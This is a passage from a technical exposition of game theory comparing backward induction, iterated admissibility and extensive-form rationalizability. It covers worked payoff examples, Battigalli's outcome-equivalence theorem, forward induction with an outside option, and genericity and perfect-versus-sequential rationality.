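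The mixture and z tie for player 1 in columns b and c, but not for player 2, who gets 2 from b against z and only 1 against the mixture. Marx and Swinkels's stronger condition rules this out. It applies to every smaller matrix that deletions could produce. Whenever some mixture of a player's other strategies does at least as well as a strategy s in every column, some mixture must either weakly dominate s or give every player exactly the same payoffs as s. Koriyama and Núñez (2013) report in *Hybrid Procedures* that Marx and Swinkels showed that games satisfying the simpler condition generically also satisfy this one. In the example, changing player 1's payoff from z against b by 0.01 in either direction makes the order of deletion irrelevant.

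The stronger condition is harder to check in a tree. Battigalli notes that, for almost all payoffs, the link between a player's effect on the outcome and on their own payoff also extends to mixtures. But no condition as simple as the absence of relevant ties describes those payoffs. For pure strategies we can compare end points in pairs, while a payoff equality involving a mixture can depend on many payoffs at once.

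Unshared indifference can cause trouble even when every order gives the same answer. Koriyama and Núñez have this example:

| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 2, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 3 | 1/2, 4 | 1/2, −1 |

L strictly dominates C. Without C, M weakly dominates T and B, and once both are gone, L is better than R. Every order of deletion therefore ends at (M, L). But this isn't a proper equilibrium. If player 1 chooses M, playing C by mistake lowers player 2's payoff by 2, and playing R lowers it by 3. Player 1 should then consider C much more likely than R, and T is better than M against C. No proper equilibrium of the full game gives the players (2, 2), their payoffs at (M, L). Koriyama and Núñez prove that, under the stronger condition, if elimination leads to a single outcome, some proper equilibrium has that outcome too. Their example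 violates even the simpler condition, because player 1 gets 2 from every row against L, while player 2 gets 3 if player 1 chooses T or B and only 2 if player 1 chooses M.

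## Perfect information: one outcome, sometimes different strategies

A game tree has perfect information if every player who moves has seen all the earlier moves, as in chess or the entry game. For almost all payoffs on such a tree, backward induction, iterated admissibility and extensive-form rationalizability lead to the same end point. But for a whole region of payoffs, they can give different answers about what a player would do after a move outside the predicted path.

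### Solving a tree from its last moves

Backward induction starts with a decision that leads only to end points. We assume the player who moves there chooses the end point with their highest payoff. We replace the decision with that end point and repeat the step on the smaller tree until we have determined the first move.

If a player's best options are tied, backward induction can pick any of them, so it may give several answers. Apt and Simon show that all the possible runs together produce exactly the subgame perfect equilibria, which are strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that begins at a single decision. Without relevant ties, there is never a choice between tied options, so the answer is unique.

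Here is a game with four possible moves:

1. Player 1 stops, which gives (3, 0), or goes on.
2. Player 2 stops, which gives (2, 2), or goes on.
3. Player 1 stops, which gives (1, 1), or goes on.
4. Player 2 either keeps, which gives (0, 4), or shares, which gives (4, 3).

At move 4, player 2 keeps, because 4 is more than 3. Player 1 therefore stops at move 3, getting 1 instead of 0. Player 2 stops at move 2, getting 2 instead of 1, and player 1 stops at move 1, getting 3 instead of 2. The game ends at once with payoffs (3, 0).

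In the payoff matrix, "Stop" stands for every plan that stops at the player's first opportunity:

| | Stop | Go, keep | Go, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Go, stop** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Go, go** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 3 |

Backward induction corresponds to one order of deleting weakly dominated strategies. Whenever it rejects a move at a decision, we delete every strategy that could reach that decision and would make that move. Here we delete "Go, share", "Go, go", "Go, keep" and "Go, stop", in that order, which leaves both players with Stop.

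### Explaining an unexpected move

Player 2 gets to choose at move 2 only if player 1 has turned down a sure 3. Continuing and then stopping at move 3 would give player 1 at most 2, so turning down the 3 makes sense only if player 1 hopes for the 4 at the end. Extensive-form rationalizability takes this reasoning into account.

Pearce defined it in 1984 as a deletion procedure that is hard to follow, and Battigalli found an equivalent definition in terms of beliefs:

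- **Beliefs.** At each decision, a player has a belief about the opponents' strategies that fits the moves so far. The player keeps this belief until a move contradicts it.
- **Rationality.** A strategy is rational if, given these beliefs, it is optimal at every decision that the strategy itself doesn't rule out.
- **Rounds.** The first round keeps the rational strategies. In each later round, players must explain what they have seen with opponents' strategies that survived as many earlier rounds as possible. The round keeps the strategies that are rational under beliefs of this kind.

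Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) call the attitude behind the third condition "strong belief", which means believing something for as long as the observed moves don't contradict it.

In the four-move game, the first round deletes player 1's strategy "Go, stop", because player 1 can get 3 by stopping at once. It also deletes player 2's strategy "Go, share", because keeping at move 4 gives player 2 a higher payoff. It leaves player 1's strategy "Go, go", which would give player 1 a payoff of 4 if player 2 shared.

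In the second round, player 1 no longer expects player 2 to share, so "Go, go" gives 2 or 0 and is worse than stopping. If player 1 goes on, player 2 must explain it by "Go, go", the only first-round survivor that goes on. Player 2 then expects 4 from going on and keeping, against 2 from stopping, so the procedure deletes player 2's Stop.

| Round | Extensive-form rationalizability deletes | Backward induction deletes |
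|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Go, stop" and "Go, share" | "Go, share" |
| 2 | "Go, go" and player 2's Stop | "Go, go" |
| 3 | | "Go, keep" |
| 4 | | "Go, stop" |
| What remains | Stop against "Go, keep" | Stop against Stop |

Backward induction and extensive-form rationalizability both predict that player 1 stops immediately. If player 1 goes on anyway, player 2 stops under backward induction but goes on under extensive-form rationalizability.

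In Battigalli's description, player 2 attributes to player 1 the "less irrational" of the two strategies that continue the game. Critics such as Reny and Kaushik Basu objected that the theory seems to assume common knowledge of rationality at points that rational players would never reach. Battigalli replied that the theory requires common belief in rationality only at the start of the game. After a surprise, each player falls back on the strongest hypothesis that still fits the moves so far. He conceded that the theory leaves out attempts to manipulate an opponent's beliefs by pretending to be irrational.

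### What "coincide" means

In 1997 Battigalli proved that extensive-form rationalizability, iterated weak dominance and backward induction lead to the same end point in every finite perfect-information tree without relevant ties or chance moves. The theorem holds whether iterated weak dominance allows dominance by mixed strategies, as in iterated admissibility, or only by pure strategies. Every combination of surviving strategies leads to the backward induction end point, but the surviving strategies needn't be the backward induction strategies.

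The disagreement about strategies in the four-move game doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, because each comparison above comes out the same way if every payoff changes by less than 0.5. On this tree, the procedures therefore disagree about player 2's plan throughout a region of payoffs with positive volume, although they agree about the end point for almost all payoffs.

Qian (2016), in *Three Essays on Game Theory*, concludes that an outside observer who sees only the play of the game can't tell which kind of reasoning the players used. That is right if the players follow the theory, but if player 1 went on by accident, player 2's response would show the difference. The two kinds of reasoning also give player 1 different reasons to stop. Under backward induction, player 1 expects a payoff of 2 from going on. Under extensive-form rationalizability, player 1 expects 1 or 0, depending on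 what player 1 does at move 3.

The equivalence doesn't include ordinary rationalizability. Player 2 can justify any plan, including "Go, share", by being certain that player 1 will stop immediately. "Go, share" in turn justifies "Go, go" for player 1. Only player 1's plan "Go, stop" is eliminated, so four of the five end points remain possible.

### Why one end point is left

The first half of Battigalli's proof shows that none of the elimination procedures can finish while more than one end point is still possible. Suppose one did. There is then a last decision in the tree from which the surviving strategies can still reach more than one end point. Each move there leads to a single end point, so the player is choosing between known payoffs, which differ because there are no relevant ties. A strategy that takes a lower payoff isn't optimal at that decision. It is also weakly dominated, because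 changing only what it does from there on improves it. Each procedure would therefore delete it, so the elimination wasn't finished. For example, after the first round in the four-move game, (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) remain possible. The last decision that can still lead to more than one of them is move 2, where player 2 chooses between payoffs of 2 and 4.

The second half, which identifies the remaining end point, is less direct. It uses Kohlberg and Mertens's "fully stable" sets. Roughly speaking, these are sets of Nash equilibria that always have an equilibrium close by when we slightly restrict the mixtures that players may use. Battigalli relies on three facts about them:

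1. Every game has a fully stable set inside a single connected piece of its equilibria.
2. Every fully stable set contains an equilibrium with the same outcome as some subgame perfect equilibrium.
3. When we delete weakly dominated strategies, a fully stable set of the original game contains a fully stable set of the smaller game.

Without relevant ties, all equilibria in a connected piece lead to the same end point. The first two facts then imply that some fully stable set leads only to the backward induction end point. By the third, part of this set survives every round of deletion. The final game has only one possible end point, so it must be the backward induction end point. The argument covers extensive-form rationalizability because that procedure deletes only weakly dominated strategies in these trees.

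Battigalli wrote that he did not know of a more intuitive proof. Heifetz and Perea (2015) later gave a direct proof in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability*.

### Proofs that change the order

Another way to prove the theorem is to show that backward induction and extensive-form rationalizability make the same kind of deletion in different orders, and that the order doesn't affect the outcome. The difficulty is that a narrower strong belief can allow more strategies. If player 2 strongly believes that player 1 will choose either Stop or "Go, go", then player 2 must expect "Go, go" once player 1 goes on. But if player 2 strongly believes that player 1 will choose Stop, going on contradicts that belief, and player 2 is free to expect "Go, stop". This is why the slow backward order can end with a different plan for player 2.

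Andrés Perea's *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome* (2018) showed that the anomaly doesn't occur at positions the surviving strategies can still reach. There, narrowing the set of strategies that players strongly believe in can only narrow their behavior. Every order of elimination therefore gives the same outcomes. Since backward induction supplies one such order, Battigalli's theorem follows.

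Chen and Micali had already proved order independence in a different way, using a new kind of dominance. One strategy "distinguishably dominates" another if the two lead to different end points in at least one case and the first gives a higher payoff in every such case. "Go, keep" dominates "Go, share" in this sense because the two lead to different end points only against "Go, go", where "Go, keep" gives 4 and "Go, share" gives 3.

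As with weak dominance under the Marx–Swinkels condition, one deletion can block another, because the dominated strategy becomes a duplicate of the one that dominated it. Two strategies are duplicates if they lead to the same end points against everything that remains. For example, once only Stop is left for player 1, player 2's Stop and "Go, keep" are duplicates. Because of such blocked deletions, Chen and Micali also allow dropping a duplicate or swapping it for the strategy it duplicates. They prove that any two complete eliminations then leave the same strategies, except that duplicates may be swapped.

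Their theorem holds for finite trees with or without ties. If a tree has no relevant ties, backward induction is a complete elimination of this kind and leaves one end point.

Catonini (2018), in *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, treats backward induction as an unfinished elimination. His version of backward induction also covers games with simultaneous moves. Continuing the elimination can only remove end points, so every outcome of extensive-form rationalizability is also an outcome of backward induction. With perfect information and no relevant ties, backward induction has one outcome, and extensive-form rationalizability always has at least one, so the two have the same outcome. Meier and Perea (2024) reach the same inclusion through a concept that combines the two kinds of reasoning.

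Catonini also points out a limit to the theorem. If we add assumptions about players' initial beliefs, forward reasoning can lead to a different outcome, even with perfect information and no relevant ties. This can't happen if the only added assumption is that players expect a particular path of play. That assumption leaves either an outcome that extensive-form rationalizability already allowed or no outcome at all.

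### When the strategies agree too

In the four-move game, extensive-form rationalizability and both versions of iterated weak dominance, with and without mixtures, delete the same strategies in each round. This isn't true of every perfect-information tree without relevant ties. Faruk Gul and Reny sent Battigalli an example in which the two versions of weak dominance differ, which exposed a mistake in an earlier draft of his paper. The version below adapts player 1's payoffs from a simplification in Catonini's paper and uses illustrative payoffs for player 2.

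Player 1 stays out, for a payoff of 2, or enters. After entry, player 2 quits or goes left or right. If player 2 quits, player 1 gets 1.5. After left and after right alike, player 1 can stop, for a payoff of 1, or pass the decision to player 3. Player 3 then gives player 1 either 3 or 0, and always prefers to give 0. Player 2's payoffs depend on what player 1 would do on each side:

| Player 1 after left / after right | Left | Right | Even mixture | Quit |
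|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop / stop | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| stop / pass | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |
| pass / stop | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| pass / pass | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 2 |

In the first round, player 1 rejects the plan to enter and stop on both sides, which removes the first row of the table, because it gives at most 1.5 and staying out gives 2. The even mixture of Left and Right is now better than Quit in every remaining row, but neither Left nor Right is better than Quit in all of them. Iterated admissibility and extensive-form rationalizability therefore delete Quit in the second round, while weak dominance by pure strategies alone never deletes it. Player 3's generous plans also disappear in the first round, so player 1 stays out under all three procedures. Under backward induction, player 1 also stays out, but player 2 would quit.

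If Quit gave player 2 a payoff of 4 instead of 2, player 2 would rank the end points in the same order, but no mixture would dominate Quit. So eliminating strategies by mixtures requires players to know each other's attitudes to risk, while eliminating them by pure strategies requires knowing only each other's rankings. Battigalli proved that in a perfect-information game, any strategy that a mixture weakly dominates is also weakly dominated by a pure strategy, so allowing mixtures makes no difference in the first round. Later rounds can differ because the remaining strategies may no longer form a perfect-information game. In this example, player 1 can still stop after left or after right, but can no longer plan to do both.

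Battigalli found a condition on the tree that prevents this. For any two decisions of the same player that lie on different paths, at least one of the following must hold:

- The player has no earlier decision that comes before both.
- The paths split at one of the player's own decisions.
- After at least one of the two decisions, nobody else moves.

Player 1's decisions after left and after right fail all three. Trees in which nobody moves twice on the same path satisfy the condition, and so do games like the four-move one, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or go on. If a tree satisfies the condition and has no relevant ties, extensive-form rationalizability and both versions of iterated weak dominance delete the same strategies in every round. Every tree that fails the condition has an open set of payoffs for which the remaining strategies stop forming a perfect-information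 game.

Correlated beliefs about several opponents make no difference to extensive-form rationalizability in perfect-information games, though they can matter for a whole region of payoffs when players move simultaneously. With perfect information, each mover sees everything that has happened, so we can replace any correlated belief with an independent one that gives each end point the same probability as the original.

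### When relevant ties remain

Battigalli also gives a game in which elimination removes no strategies. Player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 responds with l or r after L and with l′ or r′ after R. Player 2 is indifferent between the two responses in each case. Suppose player 1 gets 3 from (L, l), 0 from (L, r), 2 from (R, l′) and 1 from (R, r′). Because player 2 is indifferent and each of player 1's moves is better against some plan of player 2, neither iterated weak dominance nor extensive-form rationalizability deletes anything, and all four end points remain possible.

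Backward induction excludes (L, r) no matter how we break player 2's ties, because player 1 would choose R if she expected r. So the two methods no longer agree even about which end points are possible.

Suppose player 2 gets 1 after R and less after L. Player 2 could then announce a plan to play r after L, which would induce player 1 to choose R. The announcement is credible because player 2 would lose nothing by carrying it out, but none of these procedures accounts for such announcements.

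### Infinite trees

*Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (Apt and Simon, 2023) extends the link between weak dominance and backward induction to trees that may be infinite, as long as every play ends. Deletion may then have to continue after infinitely many rounds. Suppose the first player picks a whole number n, and a stop-or-go game with n moves follows. No finite number of rounds is enough for all these games, so we can settle the first move only after infinitely many rounds. Apt and Simon therefore continue deleting from the set of strategies that survive every earlier round.

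Elimination no longer always finds the backward induction solution, even when that solution is unique. In one of their examples, player 1 claims any real number from 0 to 100 and receives it, except that after a claim of 100, player 2 chooses between L, which gives player 1 the 100, and R, which gives player 1 nothing. Player 2 gets the same either way. If player 2 would choose R, player 1 has no best claim, because for every number below 100 there is a larger one that is also below 100. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore a claim of 100 followed by L. But elimination leaves the claim of 100 with both L and R, so player 1 may get 100 or 0.

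Apt and Simon's theorem instead requires that subgame perfect equilibria exist and that all of them give the same payoffs in each subgame. Deleting strategies in a suitable order then reduces the game to a single outcome. On finite trees, the theorem also covers every game that satisfies the Marx–Swinkels condition, even if the game has relevant ties.

### Other attitudes to uncertainty

All the procedures so far assume that players maximize expected payoff, or at least allow for players who do. People often don't maximize it, especially when they can't assign probabilities. Qian asks how much of Battigalli's theorem still holds if we assume only that players prefer a strategy that guarantees a higher payoff to one that guarantees a lower payoff.

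This is a very weak requirement. In the four-move game, it allows a player 1 who loves uncertainty enough to choose "Go, stop", which gives 1 or 2, over a sure 3. Qian still proves that the end point stays the same, as long as the theory also allows all the usual expected-payoff preferences.

At the last open decision, the player compares two certain payoffs, so even this weak requirement leaves only one end point. A theory that allows more preferences deletes only strategies that the standard theory would also delete, so we can continue its elimination with standard deletions. By Chen and Micali's theorem, the continuation reaches the backward induction end point. Deleting strategies cannot add end points, so this must be the one that was left before the continuation.

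If the theory allows *every* preference that meets the requirement, and no player has payoff ties, the rounds of deletion are the same as those of backward induction. In the four-move game, player 2's surviving plan is then to stop.

With ties, the end point can depend on the preferences we allow. In a three-player example of Qian's, player 2 has a safe move that gives 2 and two risky moves that give 1 or 4. An even mixture of the risky moves gives an expected payoff of at least 2.5 in every remaining case, so a player who maximizes expected payoff never chooses the safe move. A theory that uses only players' rankings of the payoffs can't exclude the safe move, so it allows an end point that the standard theory rules out.

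### Common knowledge of rationality

The no-ties assumption also appears in arguments that start from what players know about each other. In 1995 Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction in trees without relevant ties. In his model, which Apt and Simon set out in their tutorial, each state of the world specifies a strategy for every player. Players may be unable to tell some states apart, but they always know their own strategies. A player is rational if, at each of their decisions, including those that play won't reach, they don't know of another strategy that would give them a higher payoff from that point on.

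The proof works backward. The player at a last decision knows the payoffs and, if there is no tie, has only one rational move. Everyone can work out that move, which settles the decision before it, and so on back to the first move. A relevant tie interrupts the argument because the others can no longer infer from rationality alone which move the indifferent player will make.

Elchanan Ben-Porath's 1997 model assumes less. Players are certain of each other's rationality at the start, but a surprising move may change that belief. For generic payoffs on a perfect-information tree, this leads to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. The first round relies on the absence of ties, which ensures that a strategy is rational under some beliefs exactly when it is not weakly dominated. With ties, an indifferent player could rationally choose a weakly dominated strategy.

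Ben-Porath's assumption doesn't imply the backward induction outcome. Apt and Simon's tutorial includes a stop-or-go game with six moves, in which stopping at moves 1 to 6 gives (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), and never stopping gives (6, 5). Backward induction predicts that player 1 stops immediately. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure deletes only player 2's plan of never stopping and then player 1's, so play can continue until player 1 stops at move 5.

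Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed that extensive-form rationalizability follows if players are rational, strongly believe that the others are, strongly believe that the others strongly believe it, and so on. In generic perfect-information games, these assumptions lead to the backward induction outcome. Arieli and Aumann (2013) found a much simpler proof, using a rationality condition that they consider more compelling.

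In the four-move game, player 1 stops immediately under all three sets of assumptions, but they have different implications for player 2:

| Assumption about rationality | Player 2's choice if player 1 goes on |
|---|---|
| Common knowledge, at every decision (Aumann) | Stop |
| Common certainty at the start (Ben-Porath) | Stop or go on |
| Common strong belief (Battigalli and Siniscalchi) | Go on |

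## Imperfect information: which agreements survive and which fail on a whole region

The proof of Battigalli's theorem needs perfect information at its first step. With perfect information, the last decision that can still lead to several end points is a choice between known payoffs, so every procedure selects the same option. When players move without seeing everything that has happened, the last decision can depend on a guess about someone else's move, and different procedures allow different guesses.

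Game theorists represent this ignorance with information sets, which are groups of decision points that the player moving there can't tell apart. A strategy must therefore prescribe the same move at every point in an information set. With perfect information, every information set contains a single point. The results below also assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own moves or anything they once knew.

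### Battle of the Sexes with an outside option

Battle of the Sexes is a game in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) and *The implications of finite-order reasoning* (Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg, 2021) both study a version in which one player can decline to take part. Player 1 either stays out, for a payoff of 3, or goes in. If player 1 goes in, player 2 learns this. Player 1 then chooses U or D and player 2 chooses L or R, neither seeing the other's choice.

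| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 3, x | 3, x |
| **In-U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **In-D** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Player 2's payoff x plays no part in the reasoning, because player 2 can't affect anything if player 1 stays out.

Strict dominance removes only In-D, because it gives at most 2 and staying out gives 3. Player 2 can still justify R by being certain that player 1 stays out, and Out is player 1's best reply to R. Rationalizability therefore keeps Out and In-U for player 1 and both columns for player 2.

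Iterated admissibility also deletes In-D first. L then weakly dominates R, because they tie against Out, while L gives 2 against In-U and R gives 0. Once R is deleted, In-U gives 4, so the prediction is In, U and L. Comprehensive rationalizability gives the same prediction.

Extensive-form rationalizability makes the same deletions in the same order, but justifies them by reasoning about the tree. Player 2 learns that player 1 went in and looks for an explanation. Going in to play D makes no sense when player 1 could have had 3 by staying out, but going in to play U does if player 1 hopes for 4. Player 2 therefore expects U and plays L, and player 1 foresees this and goes in. Inferring a player's later or hidden moves from past moves is called forward induction.

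The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure stops where rationalizability does in this game. In the entry game, one round of weak dominance removed the threat to fight. Here R is a good reply to D, so it survives the first round. It becomes weakly dominated only after In-D is eliminated, and by then the procedure removes only strictly dominated strategies. Playing R can make sense if there is a tiny chance that player 1 has unusual payoffs that make In-D attractive. If player 1 stays out when the payoffs are ordinary, only the unusual type goes in, and R is the right reply.

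Now suppose we solve the later game first, as in backward induction. It has three Nash equilibria. Player 1 gets 4 in (U, L) and 2 in (D, R). In the third equilibrium, player 1 plays U with probability 2/3, player 2 plays L with probability 1/3, and player 1 gets 4/3. Since Out gives player 1 a payoff of 3, going in is better only if the players expect (U, L). Both Out and going in followed by (U, L) are therefore outcomes of subgame perfect equilibria.

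Stricter equilibrium concepts don't remove Out either. If player 2 plans R, then U is a worse mistake for player 1 than D, so even in a proper equilibrium player 2 can treat D as the more likely mistake and play R. Battigalli cited this kind of failure as a reason to want a theory of forward induction that doesn't start from equilibrium.

| Procedure | End points it allows |
|---|---|
| Rationalizability | Out, (U, L), (U, R) |
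| Dekel–Fudenberg | Out, (U, L), (U, R) |
| Subgame perfect equilibrium | Out, (U, L) |
| Iterated admissibility | (U, L) |
| Comprehensive rationalizability | (U, L) |
| Extensive-form rationalizability | (U, L) |

Every comparison behind this table holds by a margin of at least 1, so the table stays the same if each payoff changes by less than 0.5. If we draw all ten payoffs on this tree independently from the same density, the two procedures disagree in this way with probability 1/20. Player 1's payoff from staying out is the second highest of player 1's five payoffs with probability 1/5. Independently, with probability 1/4, player 2's best reply to the move that could give player 1 the highest payoff is the column that gives it, and player 2's best reply to the other move is the other column. When both conditions hold, the game is the one above up to relabelling, so iterated admissibility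 leaves a single end point and the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure leaves three.

A relevant tie doesn't cause the trouble either. Player 1 gets 0 at both (U, R) and (D, L), and player 1 moves at the point where the two paths separate. But player 1 can't switch between these end points alone, because player 2's choice would also have to change, and player 2 doesn't see whether player 1 chose U or D. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg therefore use Battigalli's restatement of the definition in terms of plans, which compares only end points that a player can switch between alone. By that definition this game has no relevant ties, and changing one of the zeros to 0.1 wouldn't change the predictions anyway.

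### Weak dominance and sequential best responses

Iterated admissibility and extensive-form rationalizability agree in this example for a general reason. Each round of iterated admissibility eliminates weakly dominated strategies, while each round of extensive-form rationalizability eliminates strategies that are not sequential best responses. A strategy is a sequential best response if it is optimal at every information set it doesn't rule out, given some system of beliefs that the player revises only when the moves contradict them.

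A strategy that isn't weakly dominated is always a sequential best response. It is a best reply to some full-support belief, and no move can contradict such a belief, so the player can update it throughout the game. If the strategy were not optimal at some information set, the player could improve it there. The improved strategy would then have been better from the start, because the belief gives that information set positive probability.

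A weakly dominated strategy can still be a sequential best response. In Asheim and Dufwenberg's matrix, U weakly dominates D, but D ties with U against L and is a best reply if the player is certain of L. Each player moves once, at the start, so D is also a sequential best response. Shimoji (2004), in *On the equivalence of weak dominance and sequential best response*, identified conditions under which a strategy is weakly dominated exactly when it isn't a sequential best response, and explored the implications for extensive-form rationalizability.

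For almost all payoffs on a given tree, the two tests agree. The proof resembles the one that uses a subsidy for payoff matrices, except that the subsidy is now given move by move. Given a strategy s of some player, that player receives an extra t for each move that follows s, until the first move that departs from it. The path to an end point determines how many times the player receives t, so the subsidy changes only the payoffs at the end points.

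Suppose that at some value of t, a mixture m weakly dominates s.

1. Find an information set where some strategy in m departs from s and before which none does. All the strategies in m follow s up to that point, so they reach it whenever s does.
2. Lower t a little. Wherever play reaches that information set, s loses at least one more payment than the departing strategy, and no strategy in m loses more than s.
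3. The mixture was already at least as good as s, so it is now strictly better against every opposing strategy that lets play reach the information set. No belief held there can make s optimal, so s is no longer a sequential best response.

On each line of payoffs that differ only in t, s is therefore both weakly dominated and a sequential best response for at most one value of t. By Fubini's theorem, the payoffs where this happens form a null set. In Asheim and Dufwenberg's matrix, U dominates D when t is zero or negative, and D is a best reply to L when t is zero or positive, so both hold only when t is zero.

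The same argument works in later rounds if we compare strategies only against the opposing strategies that remain. At any information set those strategies can reach, extensive-form rationalizability requires the player to believe that opponents are using them, which justifies the comparison in step 3. There are finitely many sets of remaining strategies, so the exceptional payoffs still form a null set. For all other payoffs, iterated admissibility keeps every strategy that extensive-form rationalizability keeps.

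In the other direction, a strategy that survives several rounds of iterated admissibility is a best reply to a full-support belief over each successive set of survivors. At each information set, the player can use the belief over the smallest of these sets that is consistent with the moves so far. These beliefs may be inconsistent with one another, because the player might switch from one to another when no move has contradicted the first. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg avoid this by having the player keep each belief until a move contradicts it. The strategy stays optimal, and the player still believes in the smallest set consistent with the moves.

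So for almost all payoffs on a fixed tree, the two procedures delete the same strategies in every round, provided that beliefs may be correlated when there are three or more players. Battigalli's theorem for perfect information covers these two procedures and backward induction, and only backward induction drops out of the agreement when information is imperfect. The result also covers simultaneous moves, where, as Battigalli notes, extensive-form rationalizability is just rationalizability. There it reduces to the theorem that weak and strict dominance agree for almost all matrices.

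### When is a single game generic?

"Almost all payoffs" describes a space of games, but Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg needed a condition that they could check for one game at a time. They call a game generic if every strategy that is a sequential best response to some system of beliefs is also the only sequential best response to some system of beliefs, possibly a different one. They treat strategies that always lead to the same end points as one strategy.

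They want this because a strategy justified only by a tie can restrict what a player believes about the opponent. In one of their examples, a strategy of player 1 is optimal only if player 1 is certain that player 2 will play a particular strategy, and that strategy is optimal for player 2 under every possible belief. Any belief that justifies player 1's strategy therefore requires player 1 to think that player 2 is rational. As a result, a theorem about how many levels of reasoning can be inferred from a choice fails. In a generic game, player 2's strategy would not be optimal under some belief, and player 1 could think that player 2 might hold that belief.

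The absence of relevant ties doesn't guarantee genericity in this sense. They give this simultaneous-move game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Neither player gets the same payoff from two strategies against the same choice by the other. But D is a best reply only when L and R are equally likely, and then all three rows give an expected payoff of 2. The same coincidence kept row z from being eliminated in the game of Heifetz and colleagues.

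A game can also have relevant ties and still be generic. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma played three times, where in each round two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while a lone cooperator gets 0. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating only in the first round gives a total of 2, and so does cooperating only in the second. These two choices lead to different end points, so the tie is relevant. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg nevertheless prove that this game is generic by their definition. The tree has 64 end points, and payoffs that are sums over rounds form a null set in the space of all payoffs on it, so a theorem about almost all payoffs on that tree might not hold for this game.

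The definition holds for almost all payoffs on any tree, by the same subsidy argument. If s is a sequential best response at one value of t, then at any higher value it is the only sequential best response under the same beliefs, because every strategy that departs from it misses a payment. So the definition can fail for s at most at one value of t on each line.

With perfect information, it is enough that there are no relevant ties. Any sequential best response in such a tree is also a sequential best response to beliefs that assign probability one to a single opposing strategy at each information set. Under those beliefs the player compares known end points, no two of which tie, so there is only one best response.

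For games with imperfect information, Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg propose a stronger condition, which they call "no relevant convexities". It applies to any strategy s, any of the player's information sets that s can reach, and any set of opposing strategies that can also reach that information set. If a mixture gives exactly the same payoff as s against every opposing strategy in the set, the condition requires every strategy in the mixture to lead to the same end points as s against each of them. In the matrix above, the even mixture of U and M gives the same payoff as D in both columns, but U, M and D lead to different cells, so the condition fails.

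They prove that the condition of no relevant convexities makes a game generic and simplifies some calculations, because beliefs at different information sets no longer have to fit together. Taken literally, though, the condition excludes far more than coincidences, because it applies to every set of opposing strategies, including a set with one member. In Battle of the Sexes with the outside option, player 1's payoffs against L are 4 from In-U, 3 from Out and 0 from In-D. A mixture with weight 3/4 on In-U and 1/4 on In-D also gives 3 but leads to different end points than Out. The condition therefore fails there and at all nearby payoffs, even though the game is generic by their definition, since each surviving strategy is the only best response to some belief. The condition is useful as a sufficient condition for genericity, but it does not hold for almost all games.

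### Sequential and perfect rationality

Sequential and perfect equilibrium both use small hypothetical mistakes to handle information sets that nobody expects to reach. In a sequential equilibrium, players use the mistakes only to form beliefs in the limit, as the mistakes shrink to zero, and choose optimally given those beliefs. In a perfect equilibrium, each player's choice must be optimal while the mistakes are still small but positive.

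Blume and Zame proved that sequential and perfect equilibrium allow the same strategies for almost all payoffs on a given tree. Kreps and Wilson's earlier result had allowed for a few sequential equilibria that aren't perfect in a whole region of games. Kreps and Wilson also found that the two sets can differ only at payoffs where perfect equilibria for nearby payoffs converge to a strategy profile that isn't perfect.

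The game of Luo and colleagues with one variable payoff u shows the geometry of the difference. Player 2 answers l or r without knowing whether player 1, instead of stopping, chose L or R. Suppose that l gives player 2 one unit more than r after L, and that r gives u − 1 more than l after R. Let q be the probability of L given that player 1 hasn't stopped. Then r is optimal for player 2 if

(1 − q)(u − 1) ≥ q, or q ≤ 1 − 1/u.

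A player 2 who allows for both mistakes has q strictly between 0 and 1. With u on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the points where such a player can choose r lie above the horizontal axis and below the curve q = 1 − 1/u, so they exist only for u > 1.

We can now add limit points in two ways:

- **The closure** adds every point that is a limit of points in the region. This includes the bottom edge, q = 0, for every u from 1 upwards.
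- **The vertical closure** adds only limits along vertical lines, with u held fixed. This includes the bottom edge for every u above 1. At u = 1 the vertical line contains no points of the region, so there is nothing to take a limit of.

The closure describes sequential rationality, and the vertical closure describes perfect rationality. The two closures differ at one corner, where u = 1 and q = 0.

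### Why the two closures almost coincide

The same picture works for any game tree, but in more dimensions. Luo and colleagues call a combination of one player's payoffs, a cautious belief and an optimal strategy a "perfectly rational state". Under perfect rationality, the payoffs stay fixed while the mistakes shrink, so it corresponds to the vertical closure of the set of these states. Under sequential rationality, the payoffs may also vary, which takes some proof.

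Suppose a strategy is optimal given the limiting beliefs but falls slightly short while the mistakes are still positive. We can make it optimal by adjusting the player's payoffs, working backward from the player's last information sets. At each information set, we measure how much the chosen move falls short of the best one and add that amount to the player's payoff at every end point that follows the chosen move. An addition at an earlier information set doesn't affect the choice at a later one, because it raises the payoffs at all end points after the later set equally. The strategy is then optimal against the mistakes under the adjusted payoffs. Since the strategy is optimal in the limit, the shortfalls vanish as the mistakes do, and the adjusted payoffs converge to the original ones.

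It remains to show that the closure and the vertical closure differ only for a lower-dimensional set of payoffs. This is not true of every set. For example, the set of points (x, 0) with x rational has the whole horizontal axis as its closure, but its vertical closure is the set itself, so the two differ at every irrational x.

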